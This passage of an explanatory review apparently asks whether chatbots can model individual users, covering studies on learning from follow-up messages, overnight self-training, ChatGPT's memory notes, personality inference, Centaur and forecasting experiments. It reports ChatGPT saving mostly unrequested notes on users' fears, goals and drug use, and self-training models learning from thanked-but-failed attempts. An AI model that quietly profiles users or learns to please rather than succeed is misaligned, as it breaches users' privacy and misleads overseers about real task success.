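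It also indicates how much a persona could add. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual one, so a chatbot that was formal with everybody would rarely go wrong. Knowing the individual could help much more with answer length, since 49.9% preferred full answers and 36.0% short ones.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-ups without scores or a second model. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user complains that she said yes or no only. The method shows the model this complaint as if it had arrived before the answer, and calculates how likely each word of the original answer would then have been. "YES" is still likely, but the rest is much less so. The learning signal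 for each token is:

log (probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

If the probability of the comma drops from 60% to 6%, the signal is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely next time. Tokens whose probability rises get a positive signal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat. As in Jin and colleagues' work, the logged replies came from models other than the ones being trained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard maths and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The other two models improved only slightly.

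The same method can update a model after each new message, which would be almost literally learning from every interaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that the model adapted to simulated users with distinct preferences over the course of their conversations. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains the model to maximise whatever the user wants from a reply. Real follow-up messages are a less reliable guide to what the user wants, since a user can object to a correct answer.

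*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, combines memory with weight updates. After a series of attempts at a task, the model writes notes on what it has learned. A copy of the model with access to the notes then acts as a teacher, and the model is trained to behave like the teacher without the notes. The improved model makes further attempts, and the cycle repeats. Notes alone stopped helping as they took up more of the text the model could read at once, and moving what they contain into the weights avoids that limit. In principle, a company could use the method to train a chatbot's notes about a user into its weights.

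Dong and colleagues tested it with two text-based games as the "user side", not people. The model had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole or push a box to a target. Its success rate rose over successive rounds, and in the lake game its replies shrank to about 70% of their original length. But the lake game has the same rules for everyone, whereas people differ from one another and may thank a model for a wrong answer.

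### A model that learned every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small language model that works during the day and trains at night, and found that politeness was a serious problem. The model's main weights stay fixed, and a small set of added weights holds everything it learns. Each day it attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge then decides which attempts are good enough to train on, and overnight training makes the model more likely to repeat them. Kongsilp ran this loop 127 times, for up to a simulated year.

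Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a user asks for. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's average score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it learned almost as fast at first and then got worse. One group of these runs averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. In the year-long runs, the model judged itself but could also read the user's comments. Its score still fell to 5 by the end, while a run whose judge knew the true outcome finished at 61.

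Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a small language model that read only the user's request and reaction. Kongsilp used the second version with simulated users who behaved more like real ones. After the model failed to buy shoes for one of them, the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave the attempt full marks with 92% confidence. In three of the five runs, the model learned from one to three polite exits like this on the first night. Its scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

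The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and exits that the judge wrongly counted as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the runs with the true outcome. But clear approval was rare, so they collected only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp could not establish why the scores fell, since nearly all of the lessons were correct.

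A system that learns from users' reactions can't learn what the users don't know, even if it reads those reactions perfectly. In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see whether the agent had really changed their booking, and often thanked it when it hadn't. The judge read their gratitude correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of two models fell from completing 23% of tasks to 4%. It still fell to 13% when the judge knew the true outcome, and with three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, at 2% when the judge relied on reactions and 35% when it knew the outcome.

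All of these users were simulated, Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop, and the models were tiny by current standards. In the shop, the model learned little besides completing a purchase instead of wandering around until its time ran out. Larger models might decay less, but the errors started with the judge, and size did not completely solve that problem. A much larger model that helped train the judge also mistook half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

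In these experiments, the system has to understand people's reactions fairly well before it can learn anything useful from them, whereas the claim is that a system comes to understand people by talking to them. Jin and colleagues relied on an existing language model to recognise feedback, and Kleine Buening and colleagues relied on the ability of the model being trained to interpret complaints. Both models had gained that understanding from earlier training. The two methods used it to improve replies, and neither trained the model to predict what the user would write or do next.

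Kongsilp suggests having a model predict the user's next action, such as a purchase, a return or a repeated request, and then learn from what she actually does. A polite exit would count as no purchase, and a mistake the user missed at the time might show up later as a cancelled booking. Kongsilp has not yet tested whether such a model would keep improving over months of use.

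## What can be inferred about a person from conversation

Researchers were predicting personality from online activity well before chatbots became popular. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted personal attributes from Facebook likes. Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that personality predictions became more accurate with more likes, though each additional like improved accuracy less. The fourth step of the claim depends on a similar pattern.

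The methods based on likes did not use conversation, and they first had to be trained on many people whose questionnaire scores were known. Language models can guess from what someone has written without that training. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that they could infer attributes such as a person's location from ordinary Reddit posts. Location is fairly easy to infer because one remark about a local tram line can reveal it. A personality trait is harder to infer because it is a tendency across many situations, which no single remark can establish.

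### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

ChatGPT's saved notes are direct evidence of what a deployed chatbot retains about its users. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 of these notes for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, who donated histories they had requested from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The notes came from 65 of these users.

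ChatGPT wrote 96% of the notes without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save". The search could miss requests worded differently, but it would have to miss a great many to change the finding that most notes were unrequested.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted the notes by the mental states they mentioned, and 52% of the notes mentioned at least one. One note recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over career decisions. Another recorded that marijuana helped the user slow down and not rush through tasks. But 73% of the psychological notes concerned desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, while only 14% mentioned emotions and 11% beliefs. "Psychological" is therefore a broad label that covers even a note that someone wants to improve their self-regulation. A planner may still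 find a list of someone's goals more useful than a personality score.

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, about 84% of the words in a note also appeared somewhere in the user's history. They describe this as 84% of the notes being directly grounded in what users said, but the figure measures only word overlap. The history also included earlier notes, so a note that repeated an old one would score well even if the old one was wrong. The overlap with the message that prompted the note was only 47%.

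GPT-4o's ratings are a better guide to how much ChatGPT inferred. GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as things users had said outright or in other words, 14% as following logically from what users said, and 9% as having weak support or none. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. Some notes looked unsupported only because they drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to.

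So ChatGPT knew about these people's psychology mostly because they had told it. The second step of the claim holds in this modest sense, but a system that writes down what people say about themselves will also write down what they get wrong. The conversations also contained more information than ChatGPT saved. Dash and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate its note-taking and applied them to messages that had not prompted a note. There were then far more notes, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%.

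The sample is small and unusual. Of the 80 users, 58 were men, nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, and each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The notes also came from the tool that saves them during a conversation, so they may differ from those written by ChatGPT's newer background process.

### Consistent and wrong

Inferring a trait that nobody has stated is harder. Researchers usually test these inferences by comparing a model's estimate with the person's own questionnaire scores. An estimate is reliable if the model repeats it when asked again, and valid if it is correct.

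In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found a wide gap between the two. They used interviews in which American adults described recent emotional and social experiences to a human interviewer. After excluding people with incomplete questionnaires, they had three language models read the transcripts of the remaining 518 and rate each person on the Big Five.

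The ratings changed little across three runs. Agreement between runs, where 1 means identical scores every time, ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. But the highest correlation with people's own scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. No model got above 0.15 on any other trait, and some correlations were negative.

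Noise in the questionnaire cannot explain results this low. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, so its scores were probably rough. But if its reliability was only 0.5 and the model's was 0.95, the highest observable correlation would still be √(0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.69.

A chatbot that steers the conversation seems to do better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people. It asked questions chosen to bring out a trait, such as whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model read all 20 conversations and scored the person. Its scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

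With only 33 people, those correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.04 to 0.64 for the correlation of 0.38, and about 0.30 to 0.77 for the correlation of 0.58. Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods statistically equivalent on three traits because the average scores did not differ significantly. This is a weak test, since a chatbot that gave everyone the group's average score would pass it. The methods did not pass it on extraversion, the trait with the highest correlation, because the chatbot ranked people fairly well but its average score differed from the other method's.

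The participants rated the accuracy of both profiles at about 4 out of 5, even though the two often disagreed. A user's feeling that a chatbot has understood her is therefore poor evidence that it has.

How much a conversation reveals also depends on its purpose. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Peters and colleagues in which 600 Americans talked to GPT-4 while it played different roles. When its role was to assess personality, its estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at about 0.45. They were least accurate when it acted as a neutral assistant, which is how most people use a chatbot. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has little reason to mention how she handles an exhausting day.

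Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, asking whether each trait was present. No combination of model and instructions was consistently reliable, and none beat the best systems from before language models. Adding psychological descriptions of the traits to the instructions reduced unusable answers but made the models more inclined to say a trait was present. Openness and agreeableness were the easier traits to detect, and extraversion was among the hardest. In Matšenas and colleagues' conversations, however, extraversion was the easiest and agreeableness the hardest. The two studies used different samples and methods, but a general skill at reading personality should not depend this much on the setting.

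People still outperformed GPT-4 in one comparison that Di Cursi and colleagues describe. Derner and colleagues had 155 Czech participants write four short letters each. The participants' partners predicted their traits better than GPT-4 did, which is unsurprising, but so did two outside raters. GPT-4 often rated traits high and rarely rated them low.

### Beating the average

A weak correlation can be real and still leave a model worse than the population average. Suppose scores on a five-point trait scale have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 0.8. Guessing the average for everyone then gives a typical error of 0.8 points (the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily). If a model's scores have the right average and vary as widely as people's real ones, its typical error depends on its correlation *r* with them:

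typical error = 0.8 × √(2 − 2*r*)

At a correlation of 0.25, the model's error is 0.98, which is worse than the 0.8 from guessing the average for everyone. The two errors are equal at a correlation of 0.5. The model can do better by moving its guesses closer to the average the less it knows about the person, which reduces its error to 0.8 × √(1 − *r*²). That is 0.77 at a correlation of 0.25, about 3% lower than the error from guessing the average, and 0.65 at a correlation of 0.58, almost a fifth lower.

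A correlation therefore measures only how much a model could gain from what it has read. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the average error was generally above one point for every trait except openness, so guessing the average score for everyone would probably have been more accurate.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4 and three small open models posts from 125 Facebook users, each of whom had at least 25, and asked the models to fill in a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as each user would. They then repeated the test without showing the models any posts.

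The posts helped in some cases. Meta's Llama, answering the whole questionnaire at once, cut its average error on agreeableness from 1.33 points to 0.68. GPT-4 improved less, from 0.58 to 0.50 on openness and from 0.69 to 0.60 on agreeableness when it answered one question at a time. In other cases, they made no difference or made the answers worse. On openness, Llama and Google's Gemma had an average error of 0.47 without the posts, which was lower than GPT-4's error with them.

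The study's main population baseline was also easy to beat, because it drew scores at random from the distribution in a large survey. Its average error on openness was 0.68. For normally distributed scores, a random draw has an average error about 41% larger than a guess of the mean. By that ratio, guessing the mean would have an average error of about 0.48, slightly lower than GPT-4's 0.50. The 0.48 is a rough estimate because the Facebook users scored unusually high on openness.

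That skew also made GPT-4 look more accurate than it was. Its average error on openness was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. A model that assumes people are open-minded will do well on a sample of open-minded people. GPT-4 did worst on the users for whom an individual profile would have been worth having, since the average already described the others quite well.

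Some of these errors may have arisen when the models filled in the questionnaire rather than when they read the posts. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each user's true Big Five scores instead of posts, only GPT-4 convincingly gave answers that matched them, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism.

Models newer than GPT-4 and the small open models have not obviously solved the problem, at least with essays. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on two standard collections of text, one of which consists of essays whose writers are labelled as having or lacking each trait, with a nearly even split. If the labels are coded as 1 and 0 and the model's scores are read as probabilities, its error on the essays corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-Max did slightly worse than that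 baseline, at about 0.26.

### Whether more text helps

All of these studies gave the models limited text. The Facebook users' posts had a median length of 867 words, far less than a regular chatbot user types in a year. If accuracy rose steadily with the amount of text, weak results from short texts would matter much less.

Zhu and colleagues varied the length of their interviews and found that the effect on accuracy depended on the measure. With about 100 tokens of text, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, they peaked at about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full interview did not improve the correlations, and it produced the largest typical errors, up to 1.63 points for agreeableness. But it also produced more exact matches, and the share for openness rose from 24% to 49%.

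These results are compatible. A model that reads more may give more extreme ratings, which are exactly right more often but further off when they are wrong. The full interviews did lead the model to rate far too many people as highly open. Extra evidence, even if genuine, can make a model's errors larger without a rule for pulling its guesses back towards the average.

Di Cursi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the six longest sets of Facebook posts a piece at a time. As the amount of text grew, the error fell for some people and traits, stayed flat for others and sometimes rose. Results from the small open models were more erratic, and Gemma stopped giving usable answers beyond about 3,500 words. Six people are too few to establish an average trend, and one person's error can fluctuate even when the average falls, but a strong effect of length should still have been visible.

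Accuracy may have risen with likes partly because the Facebook researchers fitted their models to people with known scores, so the models could learn how much weight to give each like. The language models here had no such training. Fine-tuning can help, as in a study of Chinese counselling sessions reviewed in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, where a small model trained for the task outperformed a much larger one that was not. In that study, predictions became stable only after at least 30% of a session.

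Another likely reason is that cues overlap. A like for a band and a like for a political party are different kinds of evidence, whereas the second half of an interview about a stressful month mostly repeats the first. The approximation for correlated cues predicts a quick early gain and then very little, which fits the jump between 100 and 1,000 tokens, with no further jump afterwards.

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer than the work above to covering months of talking to a chatbot. It uses ten people's conversations with an AI companion, totaling 27,218 messages over as many as 120 days, although two people account for 73% of the messages. For each person, language models drew up a persona describing how he or she thinks, feels and makes decisions, with every entry tied to particular messages. People then reviewed each persona.

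Three current AI systems read each full history and wrote their own persona from it. They recovered 86% to 89% of what the reference persona contained, but only 56% to 59% of what they wrote appeared in the reference. Each system agreed closely with its own repeated runs, at 0.93 to 0.95, so the entries missing from the reference were not random errors.

Nobody compared the reference personas with a questionnaire or with the person's later behaviour, so an entry missing from the reference might still be true of the person, even if the messages did not support it. The result does indicate that the systems claimed more than the reference supported, even with months of conversation to draw on.

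Behnam and colleagues also tested how earlier messages affect a chatbot's next reply. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it matched a reference reply.

| Earlier messages supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.431 |
| The last three | 1.622 |
| The last ten | 1.625 |
| Ten chosen by matching keywords | 1.426 |
| The ones recorded as needed for the reply | 1.763 |

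Going from three recent messages to ten made almost no difference, and ten messages found by keyword did no better than no messages at all. The right messages did improve on the three most recent, and the gain was largest, at 0.455 points, for the 167 replies that depended on something from outside the current exchange.

Such cases are rare and hard to spot. In a random sample of users' messages, only 3.4% needed anything from outside the current exchange. For those that did, the furthest message needed was typically 2,157 messages back. A model that predicted from the latest messages whether the past was needed did barely better than chance. Giving the chatbot history also led it to bring up the past unnecessarily. On messages that needed nothing from earlier, it did so 61% of the time when given ten earlier messages chosen without regard to the current one, and never when given no history.

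A longer history can therefore improve a user model only if the system finds the few relevant parts and ignores the rest. *RealCompanion* does not test whether a longer history improves predictions of what someone will do, so it does not settle the fourth step of the claim for behaviour.

### Putting probabilities on a user model

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that observes what someone does on a computer, for example through screenshots. It writes its inferences about the person in plain language, gives each a confidence rating, and revises them as it observes more. Unlike Grundy, it does not need a designer to list the possible inferences in advance.

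Lin and colleagues' AI YOU updates its numerical estimates of a person with explicit arithmetic. A language model reads the conversation and fills in a 22-part profile that includes the Big Five, loneliness and attachment style. Each new numerical estimate comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system subtracts this confidence from 1 to get a variance, a measure of uncertainty, with a minimum of 0.001. It then averages the old and new estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance.

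Suppose the system starts with an extraversion estimate of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The language model reads a lively message and estimates 0.8 with a confidence of 0.75, which corresponds to a variance of 0.25. Because the variances are equal, the system averages the two estimates to get 0.65, and the variance falls to 0.125. After ten such messages, the estimate is 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.15. After a hundred, it is 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

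The formula's confidence estimate rises with every message, even when the message adds no new information. It counts a hundred lively messages from one good week as a hundred independent observations, the same mistake that turned 59% into 96% in the example of the anxious user. AI YOU has a safeguard against traits that appear only in weakly supported context, but it does not correct for repeated instances of the same cue.

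The confidence ratings are another weak point, because they come from the language model itself. Matšenas and colleagues cite a study by Piastra and Catellani in which GPT-4's stated confidence in its personality estimates poorly predicted their accuracy.

AI YOU therefore adds a check called conformal prediction. It divides each trait into bands and uses people with known scores to measure how low a probability the model sometimes gives the correct band. For a new person, it keeps every band whose probability is above a cut-off, which is set so that the kept bands should include the true one at least 90% of the time. This works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, provided the new people resemble those in the test, but a worse model has to keep more bands.

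Across the tests, the kept bands included the true one 92% to 98% of the time. The system kept 2.3 to 2.9 bands on average, so it usually could not narrow them to one. The kept bands reflected its uncertainty, as the calibration test requires, but it had not learned much more about the person. For GPT-5.4 on the essays, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.21, which is still large, while the average error fell only from 0.451 to 0.438. Both collections contain posts or essays rather than conversations, so these tests did not measure whether the profile improves over months of talking to one person.

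### User models inside the network

A chatbot can also represent its user in its internal activity without writing anything down, as Andreas's small network did with authors' beliefs. Andreas detected these representations with a probe, a classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. To build a probe for education, researchers collect conversations from users whose education is known, record the model's activity as it reads them, and train the probe to predict education from that activity. They then test the probe on conversations not used in training.

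*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) describes a dashboard that uses probes to show people what a chatbot assumes about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during a conversation. Users can also change an assumption, which alters the model's internal activity and therefore its replies.

The second feature matters because a successful probe shows only that information is present. The model might never use it, just as someone listening to a recording for an address might ignore the clues to the speaker's age. If changing the model's internal activity changes its replies, the model is using something in that activity. The model can still be wrong about the user, as when a probe accurately shows that a chatbot has mistaken a nurse for a doctor.

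The attributes on Chen and colleagues' dashboard are broad social categories, more like Grundy's stereotypes than a model of one person. The internal activity exists only while the model is processing a conversation, so the model recomputes its estimates from whatever text it receives next.

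## How well models predict people in general

Inferring something about a person helps a planner only if it helps predict what that person will do. There is much stronger evidence that models can predict how people in general behave than that they can infer personality, although little of the evidence on prediction comes from conversations with chatbots. Some researchers have trained language models on the choices people made in psychology experiments. Others have asked ordinary models to forecast experimental results before they were published.

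### Centaur and Psych-101

The best-known model trained on people's choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, and trained it further on Psych-101. This dataset contains transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript describes one person's whole session in plain English, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between "bandits", imaginary slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory or how people learn categories.

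The training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added small tables of new ones, called low-rank adapters. If a layer multiplies its input by a table of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers (64 million in total), an adapter adds a correction made from two tables of 8,000 by 8 (128,000 in total). Centaur's adapters were 0.15% of the size of the original model, and training them took about five days on a single processor. Only the people's responses counted towards the training score, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than the wording of instructions.

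Before each choice, Centaur gives every option a probability. Its score for that choice is:

score = −ln (probability given to the option the person chose)

Lower scores are better, and with two options, always answering 50% scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44 on people it had not been trained on, which means it typically assigned a probability of 64% to what they did. The table converts all the main results this way.

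| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task, extra option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

The 14 cognitive models are established ones from psychology and statistics, each designed for a particular kind of task. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. Llama did almost as well as the cognitive models without any extra training, so ordinary text must contain a good deal of information about how people choose.

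The other tests differed more from the training data. Psych-101 includes a task in which people send spaceships to other planets to look for treasure, and Centaur also predicted choices in a version with magic carpets. It still predicted well when a task had three bandits instead of two. Its 28-point lead over the cognitive model on that test is partly due to the cognitive model, which Binz and colleagues had fitted to the two-bandit version and which did little better than chance. The extra training helped even with logical reasoning, which they had left out of Psych-101. Centaur did well on six further experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

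The comparison with cognitive models somewhat favors Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model once for everybody, whereas researchers typically fit such models to each participant. Centaur reads all of a person's earlier choices in the session, so it has a chance to learn how that person tends to choose.

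### Removing the task

Liu and Ding tested whether Centaur's predictions depended on the task at all. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and changed its input in three ways. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they deleted everything except the person's earlier key presses, and in the third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

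If Centaur had followed the instructions, it would have answered J every time and predicted people very badly. Instead it kept predicting their real choices and beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four when given no instructions, and on two when given only the key presses. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

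The instruction to output J is a weaker test than it seems. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people did, and the people in the transcripts had still never received that instruction and pressed other keys too. Someone watching them would also soon stop expecting J. The version with only key presses is more informative, because it shows how much of Centaur's success on some tasks could come from habits such as repeating the last choice. But Centaur predicted people's choices significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

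Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the broader programme but enough "to shift the burden of proof". Live Science had received no answer to its questions from the Centaur team when it published. The finding matters to a planner because planning often means predicting how people would behave if told something different. If a model relies on people's earlier choices, its predictions will be slow to reflect the change.

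### Predicting one choice and simulating a session

Namazova and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Centaur's main scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's actual earlier choices. To simulate a person, a model has to generate each choice from a history that includes its own earlier choices instead.

They illustrate the difference with a model that usually predicts a repeat of the previous choice. Suppose bandit A pays out on 80% of rounds and bandit B on 20%, and after 50 rounds the two swap. A player chooses A for 55 rounds, notices the change, and chooses B for the remaining 45. A model that always gives a 95% chance of repeating the last choice favours the option the player chose in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the player's actual choices is about 92%, which looks excellent.

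If the same model plays the game itself, it switches bandits about once every 20 rounds, whether or not the current one is paying out. It spends half its time on the worse bandit and wins about 50 times, while the player can expect about 77 wins. The model doesn't take rewards into account. It predicted well because its input included the player's previous choices, which showed which bandit she had settled on. It was wrong only when she changed her mind, which is the one thing the experiment was designed to study.

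Namazova and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in Centaur. In a similar game, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama but adapted less when it played the game itself. In some runs it kept choosing the first bandit long after that bandit had stopped giving rewards. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model rather than people, so the result is only indirect evidence about human behaviour.

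The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines, knowing whether they have one free choice left or six. They explore more with six because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it didn't show this pattern when it played the task itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made far more errors than people did, and the specialised model did better at both prediction and simulation.

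Binz and colleagues had also run simulations, with better results. On the horizon task, Centaur's average score was 54.1 and people's was 52.8, and they report that it explored about as much as people do when uncertain. The scores are compatible with Namazova and colleagues' results, since two players can earn the same total in different ways. The findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. The two teams measured exploration differently, one by fitting a parameter to the choices and the other by tracking the share of good choices over the rounds.

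One-step predictions might be enough for a chatbot that plans one message ahead, but a chatbot that plans a whole conversation has to simulate the user's future replies.

### Prediction without explanation

Many psychologists think better predictions would not be enough to show that a model explains the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that even if Centaur behaved like a person under every experimental manipulation, it would be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind, though they consider Psych-101 a valuable resource. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and says the same method could model any behavioural data, including non-human data.

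Binz and colleagues used Centaur's predictions to find where an explanation of people's choices was failing, although Centaur did not explain the choices itself. In the experiment, participants chose between two products using expert ratings. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than the three in the original study but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and a person can read and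 understand it.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to inferring a humanlike mechanism from humanlike output, which they call the ascription fallacy. An aeroplane, for example, flies without working the way a bird does. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task, the one with the spaceships, but no training on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without such training also predicted brain activity as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur's ability to do this as a sign that it was becoming more like people internally.

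This is a persuasive argument about minds, but it barely weakens the claim about planning. If ordinary language models can predict choices this well from a description of the task, a company would not need ten million recorded choices to get a usable population model. Only the objections about altered instructions and simulation count against the claim, because they concern what happens when circumstances change.

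### Forecasting experiments

A planner usually wants to know how much difference an action will make. Experiments measure this as a treatment effect, the average outcome among people who received a message or programme minus the average among those who did not. Language models first predicted these effects well in 2024. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast the findings of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

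*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues from the same year, extended this to 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as various people would after reading each version of the material, then compared the average answers to predict each effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

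Forecasts can correlate perfectly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1. Commenting on the version published in Nature in 2026, Bickley, an academic at QUT's School of Economics and Finance, notes that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. Such a model can choose the best of several messages, but it may recommend a campaign that isn't worth the money. Halving every forecast would correct a consistent twofold exaggeration. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

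Models are worse at predicting interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, as when a message persuades young people but puts off older ones. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. A planner needs to predict interactions if it is to treat groups differently.

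Training models on more data from experiments seems to improve their predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. On studies left out of the training data, the model's predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to people's than before this training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

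But a model can predict people's answers fairly well and still misjudge the effect of a treatment. Suppose people without the treatment average 60 on some scale and people with it average 62. A simulation that predicts 60 and 70 is fairly close on both averages, but it puts the effect at 10 instead of 2. One that predicts 75 and 77 is further off on both averages but gets the effect exactly right.

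Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from a study of 11 ways to change people's views and actions on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They had three language models simulate each participant, and compared them with simple statistical models fitted to the same data. The language models were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100 on individual answers, only slightly worse than the statistical models' 23 to 24. On treatment effects, the language models' error was about twice that of the statistical models, roughly 9 points against 4.

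Choosing instructions by how realistic the simulated answers were made estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers gave the most realistic results but increased the error in eight of nine comparisons. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of nine, but a researcher checking only for realism would not reliably have chosen that method.

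The errors were largest in predicting what people did, rather than what they believed. Belief in climate change and action on it correlated at only 0.11 among the real participants, but at 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated ones, whose actions therefore matched their beliefs much more closely. The statistical models had the advantage of the study's own data, and all three language models were small and have since been replaced. Even so, a chatbot that learns mostly from what people write would risk the same error, because it reads their opinions far more often than it sees what they do.

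### Results the models could not have read

When a test uses published studies, the model may have read the results during training. The newest test, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), addresses this problem by using experiments that economists had registered in advance and whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models were trained. Vivalt gave six models the registered plans, without web access, and asked them to predict the size of each effect with a range of uncertainty. One question was how much a set of pricing offers would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. After screening, she had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

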